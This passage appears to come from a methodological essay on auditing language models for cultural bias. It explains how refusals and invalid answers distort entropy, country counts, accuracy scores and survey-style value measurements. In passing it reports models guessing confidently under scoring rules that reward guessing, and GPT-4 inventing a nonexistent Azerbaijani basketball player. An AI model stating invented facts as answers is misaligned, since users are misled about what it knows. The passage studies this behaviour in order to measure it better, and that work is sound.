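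The recalculated figures are likewise references per 100 valid answers. They equal the share of valid answers that name an own country only if no response names more than one. A Spanish response that mentions both Mexico and Peru could count twice, which would raise the figure for a model that often gives lists. The changes in rank above therefore reflect references per answer, and the small ones might disappear if responses were counted instead. To get a true share, an auditor can count each response once if it names at least one own country. *Location Not Found* does this for the American answer.

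### Why entropy leaves out missing answers

Normalised entropy leaves out refusals and other missing answers because its formula uses each country's share of the references, and those shares must add up to 1. The CROQ results table therefore mixes denominators. In the row for Command R, the 43% for own countries is based on all prompts, while the entropy of 0.59 is based only on references.

Adding "no answer" as an extra category would not help. In the earlier example, the 80 valid answers were divided 40, 20, 10 and 10 between four countries, which gave a normalised entropy of 0.875. Counting 20 refusals as a fifth category raises the entropy to 0.914, so the refusals make the model appear more culturally balanced.

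Missing answers still affect entropy indirectly, by making the sample smaller. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) proves that entropy calculated from observed frequencies is too low on average. The entropy formula is concave (its graph curves downwards), so random errors in the frequencies lower the result more than they raise it, and these errors are larger in small samples. A standard remedy, the Miller–Madow correction, adds (K − 1)/(2m) nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms) before normalisation, where K is the number of categories observed and m the number of answers. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) works with five answers at a time, for which the correction can reach 0.4 nats. With 1,000 answers and 50 countries, it is about 0.025 nats.

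### Why the number of countries depends on valid answers

A count of distinct countries is much more sensitive to missing answers, because each answer is another chance to name a new country. The model from the earlier example, which names Japan 990 times and ten other countries once each, has a count of 11. Suppose it had refused 400 of those 1,000 prompts, chosen at random. Each of the ten rare countries would have a 60% chance of remaining in the results, so the expected count would be 1 + 10 × 0.6 = 7. The count would fall even though the model was just as likely to name each country when it answered.

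Entropy changes less. If the remaining 600 answers are 594 for Japan and one each for six other countries, entropy before normalisation falls from 0.114 to 0.107 bits. But if the auditor sets K to the number of countries named, normalised entropy rises from 0.033 to 0.038, because the denominator falls from log 11 to log 7. The refusals then make the model look more balanced, even though it names fewer countries.

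Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measure the diversity of factual claims in the output of 27 models with Hill–Shannon diversity, which converts entropy into an effective number of categories without dividing by log K. If the entropy H is in bits, the effective number is 2^H. A model that divides its answers equally among four countries scores 4. The Japan example scores 1.08 both before and after the refusals.

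CROQ contains real cases of unequal samples. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions of them trained to follow instructions. Every model received the 1,320 English questions.

| Model | Valid answers, base | Countries, base | Valid answers, instruction-trained | Countries, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 537 | 117 | 1,307 | 174 |
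| Gemma 2 27B | 1,292 | 80 | 1,311 | 154 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1,072 | 142 | 1,308 | 118 |

The trained version of Llama named 57 more countries, but it also gave more than twice as many valid answers, so the counts alone don't show that it draws on a wider range. Gemma's two versions gave nearly equal numbers of valid answers, so missing answers can't explain why its country count almost doubled. The Qwen base model named more countries in fewer valid answers, so its lead would probably be wider if the samples were equal.

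Some of the base models' missing answers come from the scoring rule. Their prompt included sample answers about particular countries, and a response that only repeated one of those countries counted as missing.

The paper's entropy result for Llama is more reliable. Normalised entropy was 0.79 for the base model and 0.65 after training. Small samples lower estimated entropy, so the base model's figure, which comes from the smaller sample, is more likely to be too low. The Miller–Madow correction gives about 0.81 and 0.66, assuming one reference per valid answer and K equal to the number of countries named.

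### Subsampling to equal numbers

Ecologists face the same problem when they compare the number of species in samples of different sizes. Their usual solution is rarefaction, which estimates what each sample would have shown at a common size. Schloss (2024), in *Rarefaction is currently the best approach to control for uneven sequencing effort*, describes the procedure for microbes. Applied to an audit, it has four steps:

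1. Choose a common number of valid answers, n, usually the smallest number that any model gave. Models with fewer than n have to be left out.
2. Draw n valid answers at random from each model, without putting any back.
3. Count the distinct countries in each draw, or calculate the entropy.
4. Repeat the draw 100 or 1,000 times and report the average.

For a count of countries, a formula can replace the repeated draws. If a model gave N valid answers and named country i in Nᵢ of them, the expected number of countries in a draw of n is

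Σ [1 − C(N − Nᵢ, n) / C(N, n)]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the sum runs over all countries named. The fraction is the probability that the draw misses country i. In the Japan example, drawing 600 answers from the 1,000 gives an expected 7 countries, the same number as for the model that refused 400 times. For Llama 3.1 70B, an auditor would draw 537 answers from the trained version's 1,307 and compare the result with 117. The auditor would need the saved answers, because the paper's tables list only the most common countries.

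Schloss tested rarefaction on simulated communities modelled on 12 real datasets. Without rarefaction, the number of species depended strongly on sample size, and Shannon diversity (entropy before normalisation) depended on it less. When the small samples were all in one group and the large ones in another, only rarefaction consistently kept the rate of false differences at about 5%. Sample sizes in an audit are split in the same way when a model refuses mostly in certain languages.

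McMurdie and Holmes objected in 2014 that rarefaction throws away valid data. Schloss replies that they tested a single random draw, whereas rarefaction averages over many draws and so uses the whole sample. Rarefaction can still leave some dependence on sample size. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) recalculated the entropy of agents' vocabulary at a common 703 tokens, the smallest total among its 214 valid cases. This greatly weakened the link between entropy and the amount of text but did not remove it.

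Wright and colleagues argue that equal numbers can themselves be unfair. A sample of a given size may capture nearly everything a repetitive model would say but only part of what a varied model would say, which understates the difference between them. They therefore subsample to equal coverage, the estimated probability that the next item belongs to a category already seen. Their estimate uses f₁, the number of categories seen exactly once, and f₂, the number seen exactly twice, among n items:

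coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / [(n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂]

*On species richness and rarefaction* (Shimadzu, 2018) shows that the two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about changes in species numbers over time. They also treat refusals differently. In the Japan example, the 1,000 answers include ten countries named once and the 600 answers include six, so estimated coverage is 99% for both. Equal-coverage subsampling would therefore leave the counts at 11 and 7, even though random refusals caused the whole difference. An auditor who wants to remove the effect of unequal numbers of valid answers should subsample to equal numbers. Equal coverage is better suited to comparing the full range of answers two models would produce.

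## In a test of cultural knowledge, is a missing answer a wrong answer?

A knowledge test has an answer key, so an auditor can reasonably score a refusal as a failure. If a model declines to name a common snack for preschool children in Ethiopia, a correct answer existed and the user did not get it, although the model also avoided giving a false answer. In a value survey, a question such as "How important is God in your life?" has no correct answer, so the auditor can't mark a refusal as a mistake. The same is true of an open-ended question that lets the model choose a country.

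### Three scoring rules

Suppose a test has N questions. A model answers C correctly and W wrongly, and gives no valid answer to the other M, so N = C + W + M.

**Accuracy over all questions** counts a missing answer as wrong:

C / N

**Accuracy on attempted questions** leaves missing answers out:

C / (C + W)

A **penalised score** deducts k points for each wrong answer and gives zero for a missing one:

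(C − k × W) / N

Accuracy can be calculated as the share of all prompts answered correctly or as the share of valid answers that are correct. The first equals the second multiplied by the validity rate, which is the share of prompts that receive a valid answer.

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, Model A attempts all of them and gets 60 right. Model B attempts 70 and gets 56 right (80% of its attempts) and 14 wrong.

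| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all questions | 60% | 56% | A |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 60% | 80% | B |
| Penalised score, k = 1 | 20% | 42% | B |
| Penalised score, k = 3 | −60% | 14% | B |

The penalised scores are equal when 60 − 40k = 56 − 14k, or k ≈ 0.15. Model A therefore leads only if the penalty for a wrong answer, k, is below about 0.15 points.

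Model A may have scored higher than Model B without having more cultural knowledge. Both could have enough to answer the same 56 questions, with A's lead coming from four correct guesses on the 30 questions that B skipped. On a test with four options per question, random guesses on those 30 would give B an expected 7.5 more correct answers and a score of 63.5%, higher than A's.

### Why counting abstention as an error rewards guessing

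Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that scoring rules of this kind help to explain why models state falsehoods with confidence. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that guesses when uncertain will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains, so developers who train for high scores will end up with a model that guesses. *Nature* published a version of the argument in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

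Of the ten popular benchmarks the 2025 paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including the multiple-choice knowledge tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro. The exception, WildBench, uses a judge model to score responses from 1 to 10, but its instructions may still lead the judge to rate "I don't know" below a fair response that contains invented facts.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in the prompt to answer only if it is more than t confident, and setting the penalty for a wrong answer at k = t/(1 − t). If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is

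p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, and 90% gives 9 points. (For 75%, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Some human exams, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used such penalties and stated the rule in the instructions. If an auditor adds a penalty only after collecting the responses, the models being compared had no common threshold for when to answer.

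*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models during training for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

Some newer benchmarks report errors separately from accuracy. On one, AA-Omniscience, GPT-5.5 set an accuracy record of 57% in April 2026, according to the website Live in the Future. But on the questions it did not get right, it gave a wrong answer nearly nine times out of ten and abstained on the rest. That is about 38 wrong answers and five abstentions per 100 questions, or a penalised score of roughly 19% with k = 1.

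A recent cultural test follows the same practice. For *WikiOriginQA*, Haneda, Kishinami and colleagues (2026) generated questions from Wikipedia articles that appeared in one language before any other. They accepted only exact matches to the answer key, and GPT-5 failed 79 of the 108 questions drawn from Japanese articles. When they read those 79 responses, they found 14 correct answers that used a different spelling or name, 63 errors, and two responses they classed as "other", a category that included declining to answer. They classed 44 of the 63 errors as random guesses.

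Crediting the 14 correct answers raises GPT-5's accuracy over all questions from 27% to 40%. Its penalised score with k = 1 is (43 − 63)/108, or −19%. If GPT-5 had declined to answer instead of making the 44 guesses, users would have received 44 fewer false answers. Its accuracy over all questions would still be 40%, but its penalised score would be 22%.

### What a missing answer costs the user

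Scoring only attempted questions can also hide which countries a model serves badly. Suppose a model attempts 95 of 100 questions about the United States and gets 76 right, then attempts 50 of 100 about Ethiopia and gets 40 right. Its accuracy on attempted questions is 80% for both countries. Over all questions, it is 76% for the United States and 40% for Ethiopia. The second measure is closer to what users in the two countries would experience, because a user who gets no answer isn't helped by an accurate explanation of why.

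Real refusals can follow this pattern. BLEND, the test of everyday knowledge described earlier, measures accuracy over all scored questions, so a refusal counts as wrong. When Myung and colleagues reviewed a sample of GPT-4's wrong answers by hand, they found many refusals or partially correct answers only for underrepresented places, such as Azerbaijan, North Korea, Northern Nigeria and Ethiopia. Dropping refusals from the denominator would tend to raise GPT-4's scores for the places it covered worst.

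A wrong answer can still do more damage than a missing one, because a user who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere. In the same review, 48% of the responses about Ethiopia were stereotypes. When asked for Azerbaijan's most famous basketball player, GPT-4 named "Ruslan Cfrov", who does not exist.

BLEND also treats non-answers from people more leniently than non-answers from models. When a local annotator chose "I don't know", Myung and colleagues discarded the response and collected another, usually until they had five valid ones. Annotators gave about one such response per question on average, with 1.9 in Northern Nigeria and 0.4 in South Korea. BLEND excludes a question only once three annotators have answered "I don't know", so a model that declines a question two local people couldn't answer still scores zero.

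If an auditor publishes C, W and M for each country, readers can apply any of the three rules. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) similarly reports both coverage (the share of questions answered) and risk (the error rate among the answers) for factual questions in general. It does not treat low coverage by itself as a failure.

### When a formatting problem looks like ignorance

All three rules assume that the auditor can tell a wrong answer from an unreadable one. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) show how much a score can change when a model stops answering in the expected format. They gave four small models further training (fine-tuning) on cultural material from the World Values Survey, Wikipedia and NormAd, a collection of social norms illustrated with short stories. They then tested the models on two tasks. The cultural task was to classify texts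 from ten language and culture groups, mostly as offensive or not. The other was MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that has little to do with culture.

Each cell below gives the percentage of invalid responses on the cultural task, then on MMLU.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Survey only | NormAd only | Survey and NormAd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 20.1 / 2.3 | 14.7 / 0 | 15.9 / 70.0 | 13.2 / 0 |
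| Llama 3.1 8B (instruction-trained) | 21.2 / 0 | 10.8 / 0 | 11.7 / 72.3 | 8.9 / 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.2 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9.7 / 82.7 | 5.9 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.4 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 7.5 / 10.1 | 0 / 0 |

Training on NormAd alone left three of the four models with at least 70% invalid responses on MMLU, and their scores fell. The instruction-trained Llama's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) fell from 45.4% before fine-tuning to 19.6% after this training. Gemma scored 8.1% after the same training, compared with 45.3% after training on survey data alone. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that cultural training had erased the models' general knowledge.

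Format is the more likely explanation, and Adilazuarda and colleagues also suggest that the models had become worse at following instructions. The published code searches a short reply for the heading "Answer" followed by a letter from A to D. The survey training data used the headings "Question" and "Answer", while the NormAd data used headings such as "Background", "Story" and "Explanation". Models trained only on NormAd probably learned a layout that the code could not read. When the training data included both sources, invalid responses on MMLU fell to zero and scores rose to 50.4% for Llama and 55.2% for Gemma.

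It is unclear how much the NormAd-only models still knew. Only 27.7% of Llama's MMLU responses were valid. If its score of 19.6% were simple accuracy, with invalid responses counted as wrong, Llama would have gotten 71% of its valid answers right. But the published code records an invalid response as "A" by default. If the correct letters are evenly spread, a model that always answers "A" has an accuracy of 25%, or an F1 score of 10% when averaged equally over the four letters. Gemma's 8.1% is close to that F1 score, so it may consist mostly of default answers. The table's caption also calls the NormAd-only rows "purposely inflated", so they may not be ordinary measurements. They are better evidence that format can ruin a score than of how often NormAd training causes this.

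Better formatting can be mistaken for better cultural understanding in the same way. After training on survey data, the base Llama's F1 score on the cultural task rose from 23.8% to 27.2%, while its invalid responses fell from 20.1% to 14.7%. Dividing each score by the share of valid responses roughly corrects for this and reduces the gain from 3.4 points to about 2. The instruction-trained Llama's published score fell from 30.0% to 28.0%, but the same correction makes the fall almost 7 points, because a drop in invalid responses had hidden part of the decline.

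A score far below chance also suggests that something other than lack of knowledge lowered it. In *Do You Know About My Nation?*, Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) asked eight models four-option questions about nine countries in seven languages. A model that guesses at random should get about 25%. On the locations of monuments, Llama 2 7B got 82% in English and 3.8% in Hindi. If its Hindi answers were random guesses, then only about 15% of its responses contained a readable answer. It might instead have favoured wrong options or written place names in a form that the matching missed. Tanwar and colleagues don't report how many responses were invalid, so the 3.8% can't be taken as a measure of what the model knows about monuments.

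An auditor can test for a format problem by asking the same questions in another form. BLEND has short-answer and multiple-choice versions, and the average scores by country in English on the two versions had a correlation of 0.98. BLEND's differences between countries are therefore unlikely to come mainly from the answer format.

### An audit of 213 countries without an accuracy score

*Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) asked Llama 3 8B for the 2025 figures for eight statistics about artificial intelligence, such as private investment and the number of patents granted, in each of 213 countries and territories, for a total of 1,704 queries.

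| Response | Share of queries |
|---|---|
| A number or fact | 11.4% |
| An admission that the model did not have the data | 44.0% |
| General discussion with no figure | 43.8% |
| A correction of the question | 0.7% |

Hung labels the 11.4% "factual" but acknowledges not checking any of the figures. The label describes only the type of response, so accuracy over all questions could be anywhere from 0% to 11.4%, and accuracy on attempted questions anywhere from 0% to 100%.

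The audit concludes that the model's knowledge is concentrated in higher-income countries and that it more often responds that it doesn't know when asked about the Global South. The evidence is two ranked lists, with no rates by income group. Of the 30 places with the most refusals, ten are in Sub-Saharan Africa and eight in Latin America and the Caribbean. Sub-Saharan Africa has nearly 50 countries, so a random list of 30 would include about seven of them. The list also contains rich places such as Bermuda, the Cayman Islands and Brunei.

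The 20 places that most often drew a number include Australia, Austria and Spain as well as Laos, Madagascar and Honduras, but not the United States or China. Angola is on both lists, which is possible because each place had eight questions, and some could draw a number while others drew a refusal. Places averaged less than one number each, so one or two extra responses could move a country far up the ranking. The lists are therefore weak evidence of a pattern by income.

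The choice of year is another reason to doubt that a number shows knowledge. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, so the model could not have learned the 2025 figures. For these questions, "I don't have this data" was the accurate response, and any number was at best a forecast or an old figure. A scoring rule that counts every missing answer as wrong would penalise the model for the 44.0% of its responses in which it correctly declined to answer.

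## Do the missing answers differ from the ones given?

In a value survey, where no answer is correct, leaving out missing answers is misleading only if they would have differed from the valid ones. The auditor therefore needs some idea of why answers are missing.

### Three kinds of missing answer

Statisticians distinguish three mechanisms, according to what the absence of an answer depends on.

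Answers are **missing completely at random** if their absence is unrelated to the prompt or the answer. The valid answers are then a random sample of all answers, and leaving out the rest only reduces precision. The failed GPT-5 calls in the audit by Eriksson and colleagues probably come close to this. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025), which had models fill in questionnaires about how students learn, treated its missing answers as missing completely at random. In four models' data, once one item was missing, the later ones tended to be missing too, and an item's position was unrelated to its answer.

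Answers are **missing at random** if their absence depends on something the auditor has recorded but not on the answer itself. Language can be such a factor. In the audit by Fernandez de Landa and colleagues, far more responses were missing in Hausa than in German. If the gaps are random within each language, the auditor can correct for them. Experimental conditions can also affect which answers are missing. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) found that models opted out at different rates depending on the information in the prompt, although the condition that mattered changed from one study to the next.

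Answers are **missing not at random** if their absence depends on what the answer would have been, even among otherwise similar prompts. In a knowledge test, this happens when a model declines the questions it would have got wrong. In a value survey, a model asked to rate homosexuality might decline when its rating would be low, because a low rating could offend. Its valid answers would then overstate its tolerance.

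*Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) simulated all three mechanisms in a survey of 189 people about preparing for disasters. It deleted 20% of answers at random, then deleted more from low-income and minority respondents, then more from people with low preparedness scores. Because the deleted answers were known, the study could check how well different methods restored them. An auditor of a language model doesn't have the missing answers to check against, and can't tell from the valid answers alone whether the second or third mechanism caused the gaps.

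*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) classifies refusals inconsistently. It lists safety refusals, along with exceeded rate limits, as a cause of completely random gaps, but then gives questions that trigger safety mechanisms as an example of gaps that are not random. The second description is more plausible for a value survey, because safety training targets particular subjects.

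### How large is the bias?

Let v be the validity rate, m_V the mean of the valid answers and m_M the mean the missing answers would have had. The mean of all answers is

m = v × m_V + (1 − v) × m_M

Subtracting this from m_V gives the bias from using valid answers only:

bias = m_V − m = (1 − v) × (m_V − m_M)

Suppose an auditor asks a model 100 times how justifiable divorce is, on a scale from 1 to 10. The 80 valid answers average 8, and the 20 missing ones would have averaged 3. The mean of all 100 would be 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7, so the average of the valid answers is too high by 0.2 × (8 − 3) = 1 point. With a validity rate of 98%, the same five-point difference would cause a bias of only 0.1 points. If the missing answers would also have averaged 8, there would be no bias at any validity rate.

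The auditor knows v and m_V but has to assume something about m_M. If the answers are missing at random given the language, the mean of each language's valid answers can be used to estimate the mean of its missing ones. Suppose the auditor sends 50 prompts in English and 50 in Amharic. The English prompts produce 45 valid ratings with a mean of 8, and the Amharic prompts produce 15 with a mean of 4. Pooling the 60 valid ratings gives a mean of 7. Averaging the two languages' means gives 6, which is correct if the refusals were random within each language. If the model refused in Amharic mainly when its rating would have been low, 6 is still too high.

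### Nguyen and Ahmad's measure of noise

The August 2026 audit by Nguyen and Ahmad shows how missing answers can distort a measure of reliability. They tried to place 12 models on the cultural map but could not place Llama 3.1 8B and AceGPT-7B because of refusals. They mainly questioned whether the other models' positions were meaningful, since a model may change its answer when a question is repeated or reworded.

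They put each of the map's ten items to each model 40 times. Thirty prompts varied the instruction before the question, with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being" or "a world citizen", in each of three tones: neutral, friendly and combative. The other ten repeated one neutral prompt with different random seeds, the numbers that start the software's random draws. For each pair of model and item, they calculated three standard deviations:

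- σ_seed, the spread of the model's answers across the ten seeds
- σ_prompt, the spread of its answers across the 30 wordings
- σ_culture, the spread of the different models' average answers to the item

The noise-to-signal ratio compares the first two with the third:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

For GPT-4o on abortion, the ratio is (1.03 + 0.98) / 1.46 = 1.38. A ratio above 1 means the noise in a model's answers exceeds the typical difference between models, so one run of the survey isn't enough to reliably distinguish that model from the average.

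Refusals left the ratio undefined for three of the 120 pairs formed by twelve models and ten items. Among the other 117, the median was 0.87, and 49 pairs (42%) were above 1. GPT-4o exceeded 1 on six of the ten items, while Qwen2.5-3B never did. Changing only the tone of the prompt moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 units on the map, a distance comparable to those between countries. This much noise weakens any claim about which country a particular model resembles more than it weakens the broad finding that models fall in the self-expression half.

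The ratio measures only consistency, and a model could give the same answer every time without it reflecting any culture. The ratios for commercial models are probably too low, because Nguyen and Ahmad had less control over those models' randomness. For example, they ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 at deterministic settings, so its σ_seed is zero on every item.

### Three ways to hide a refusal

Llama 3.1 8B gave no valid answer about abortion in 40 attempts. If an auditor recorded the spread of these missing answers as zero, the ratio would also be zero, which is the best possible score. Nguyen and Ahmad avoid this by leaving the spread undefined when there are fewer than two valid answers.

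Their rule doesn't catch partial refusals. AceGPT gave only 18 valid answers out of 40 on respect for authority. Those answers did not vary within either set of prompts, so AceGPT's ratio on this topic is 0.00, which counts as perfectly reliable. The highest ratio in the study, 5.56 for AceGPT on abortion, also rests on few valid answers, just 14. Nguyen and Ahmad's appendix prints the number of valid answers beside every ratio, so readers can spot such cases.

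As an illustration they do not endorse, Nguyen and Ahmad filled in AceGPT's missing answer on national pride with the midpoint of the scale. The question has four options, from "very proud" (1) to "not at all proud" (4), so the midpoint is 2.5. This placed the model at about (0.5, 1.5), nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe. Adding this position to the ten others would lower the average horizontal coordinate from 2.97 to 2.75, partly because of an answer AceGPT never gave. The paper also describes the step as filling in a zero. On standardised items, zero stands for the average country's answer, which usually differs from the scale's midpoint, so the choice of filler can change the model's position.

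In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) asked models to choose between two actions, using six versions of each question. If a model gave no valid answer to one version, they recorded a 50% probability for each action. A model that always chose the same action in five versions and refused the sixth would score (5 × 100% + 50%) / 6 = 91.7% for that action. A model that refused all six would score 50%, the same as one that answered every time and chose each action half the time.

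AceGPT often declined the survey question "How important is God in your life?", so in an earlier run Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" instead. The new wording replaced many of AceGPT's refusals with unstable answers. The reworded item was the noisiest of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45 and a maximum of 7.31. When they restored the original wording, its median fell to 0.95, abortion became the noisiest item, and AceGPT gave only four valid answers to the God question across the 30 varied prompts.

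Nguyen and Ahmad attribute the difference to this hidden refusal problem, but a change in one model's ratio can't move the median of 12 models from 0.95 to 1.45. The other models' ratios must have changed too, either because those models also answered the new wording differently or because AceGPT's answers changed σ_culture, the divisor for every model's noise. Either way, the reworded item no longer measured quite what the original did, and the countries' averages came from the original.

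### Are the most revealing questions the most refused?

Nguyen and Ahmad argue that safety-trained models are most likely to refuse the items that best separate cultures, such as homosexuality, abortion and national identity. If so, a few missing answers could remove much of the information in a survey. Only two models refused an item under all 30 wordings, which is weak evidence for a general rule, but the appendix allows a broader test. The table totals the missing answers across the 30 varied prompts, including both refusals and replies that the software could not read.

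| Item | All 12 models (of 360) | Llama 3.1 8B (of 30) | AceGPT-7B (of 30) | Other ten models (of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 64 | 30 | 21 | 13 |
| Homosexuality | 51 | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| Importance of God | 44 | 1 | 26 | 17 |
| National pride | 43 | 0 | 30 | 13 |
| Happiness | 28 | 0 | 24 | 4 |
| Respect for authority | 18 | 0 | 15 | 3 |
| Post-materialism | 10 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Trust in people | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
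| Petition signing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Autonomy index | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four items with the most missing answers are all sensitive, which fits the argument. But two models, Llama and AceGPT, account for 203 of the 267 missing answers. Llama's refusals fit the argument well. AceGPT failed to answer about its own happiness more often than about abortion or homosexuality, which suggests that it had trouble with questions that assume the respondent is a person, or with the answer format, as well as with controversial subjects. Among the other ten models, homosexuality ranks only fifth for missing answers, and Mistral 7B and GPT-4o produced 50 of the 64 missing answers. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered every time.

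Despite its name, σ_culture measures differences between models, not countries, so the claim that these items best separate cultures needs different evidence. A test would compare each item's missing answers with the spread of the 88 countries' averages. Even between models, items with more missing answers don't always differ more. Of the three items with a ten-point scale, abortion has the most missing answers but the smallest σ_culture, at 1.46, compared with 1.90 for God and 2.16 for homosexuality.

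The autonomy index also shows that an index can have no missing answers partly because of how it is scored. Respondents choose up to five qualities that children should learn. According to *Inglehart's values*, a list of the items behind the map, the index depends on whether they mention obedience, religious faith, independence and determination. A model that picks only good manners, tolerance and hard work mentions none of these four but still gets a score.

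Other audits, including the one by Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, support the more modest claim that models refuse sensitive questions more often. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* asked ten recent models 53 questions from the European Social Survey, 20 times each. For eight of the questions, at least one model never gave an answer, and most of these questions were about controversial topics or specific institutions.

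Some models did answer those eight questions, and their answers suggest what was missing. The audit scores each model from 0 to 1 for how closely its answers match those of European respondents. DeepSeek V4, which answered every question at least once, scored 0.632 on the full set and 0.608 without the eight, which implies a score of roughly 0.75 on the eight alone. The other four models that answered every question scored between about 0.75 and 0.79 on the eight, well above their scores on the rest. The refused questions were therefore not typical of the questionnaire, and removing them made these models look less like Europeans. The models that refused might have answered the eight questions differently.

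Refusals can also depend on how close a choice is. In 2023, Scherrer and colleagues gave 28 models 687 moral scenarios with a clearly better action and 680 ambiguous ones. In the clear scenarios, only Google's PaLM 2 tended to refuse, and it did so on about 1% of prompts. Several models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, refused more often in the ambiguous scenarios, despite instructions not to start with "I cannot". These models are long out of date, but they illustrate how refusals can bias results without favouring either side. If a model declines when it would have been nearly undecided, its valid answers make it look more decisive than it is.

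### How people compare

Survey respondents leave fewer questions unanswered than many models do. In the European Social Survey, the average respondent answered 45.4 of the 47 value questions, leaving 3.4% unanswered. (The audit's 53 questions include alternative versions of three of these.) For the ten models in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, the share of calls without a valid answer ranged from 0.8% for Mistral Large to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures show no single trend, although Nguyen and Ahmad expect refusals of value questions to become more common as safety training spreads. The rate rose from 8.5% to 20.8% between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and fell from 12.2% to 4.6% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

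People and models avoid some of the same questions. The questions respondents most often left unanswered were about their own position on the left–right scale (14.9%) and how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment (13.2%). Both are among the eight questions that at least one model never answered.

But similar rates can have different causes. In *Between Task Complexity and Question Sensitivity*, Jabkowski and Piekut studied why people in the same survey don't report their household income. They considered two explanations, that the figure is hard to work out and that the question is sensitive, and analysed "don't know" answers separately from refusals. For language models, failure to follow the answer format is a third cause.

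Format problems matter particularly when models stand in for survey respondents. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) simulated ten social groups answering 193 questions from the World Values Survey, with 500 responses per question. They used two methods, both based on a small model called Phi-3. One was OpinionGPT, a set of Phi-3 versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on Reddit posts from each group. The other was persona prompting, which means telling the model what kind of person to answer as. Williams and colleagues treated an invalid response as the counterpart of a person's non-response.

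| Group | People: no answer | OpinionGPT: invalid | Persona prompting: invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 1.4% | 14.4% | 5.1% |
| Conservatives | 1.6% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| Germans | 2.4% | 7.0% | 5.4% |
| Americans | 0.1% | 9.6% | 5.9% |
| Latin Americans | 2.1% | 10.7% | 5.5% |
| Middle Easterners | 2.8% | 11.3% | 5.5% |
| Men | 1.9% | 5.5% | 5.8% |
| Women | 2.7% | 8.7% | 5.6% |
| People over 30 | 2.1% | 6.5% | 6.2% |
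| Old people | 2.5% | 9.1% | 6.1% |

The simulated groups do not reproduce the differences between the real ones. Across the ten groups, the correlation between people's rates of missing answers and OpinionGPT's rates of invalid responses is about −0.13. Simulated liberals had the most invalid responses, although real liberals left fewer questions unanswered than every group except Americans. Under both methods, every simulated group gave more than 10% invalid responses on questions with numeric options. Invalid responses also became more frequent when Williams and colleagues made the sampling more random. These rates reflect the software's settings and the model's trouble with numbers, so an auditor can't treat them as a measure of a group's reluctance to answer.

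Refusal rates that differ between groups raise a separate question about unequal treatment. Whether missing responses bias the average depends on whether each one represents an opinion.

### Does a refused question have an answer?

A household that doesn't report its income still has one. A statistician who fills in the missing figure is therefore estimating a real amount, and the estimate could be checked against tax records. The bias formula relies on a similar assumption about a language model, since m_M is the average of answers that the model "would have given".

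Nguyen and Ahmad's data offer some support for this assumption. Llama gave no rating of homosexuality in the 30 varied prompts, which were run without random sampling, but it gave a valid answer in three of the ten runs with random sampling. AceGPT likewise answered about national pride in five of ten sampled runs. Whether the models answered these questions therefore depended partly on chance.

Still, a refusal doesn't necessarily conceal a rating. If Llama declines on one run and answers 8 on the next, the 8 is a new response, and nothing shows that the first run contained an 8 as well. An auditor could define the missing answer in at least three ways:

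- the answer the model gives to the same prompt on the runs when it does answer
- the answer it gives when the auditor rewords the question or presses for a reply
- the option with the highest token probability once the auditor discards the tokens that begin a refusal

If all three methods agree, the auditor can reasonably fill the gap with that answer. But they may well disagree. Rewording the question about the importance of God changed the models' answers, and a model's most probable first token can differ from its written answer. When the methods disagree, neither m_M nor the bias has a single value.

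More sophisticated imputation (filling in missing values) doesn't solve this. Multiple imputation fills each gap several times with plausible values based on the observed data, then widens the margin of error to reflect how much the completed datasets differ. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* filled each isolated gap five times in one of its comparison methods. This makes sense for people's preparedness, which exists whether or not they report it. But if a model has no settled answer to a question, there is no missing value to estimate, however many imputations are used.

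The auditor can instead leave missing answers blank and report each item's validity rate alongside the valid answers. An auditor who needs to place the model on the map could state which definition of the missing answer they used, or plot the model once for each of the four possible answers.

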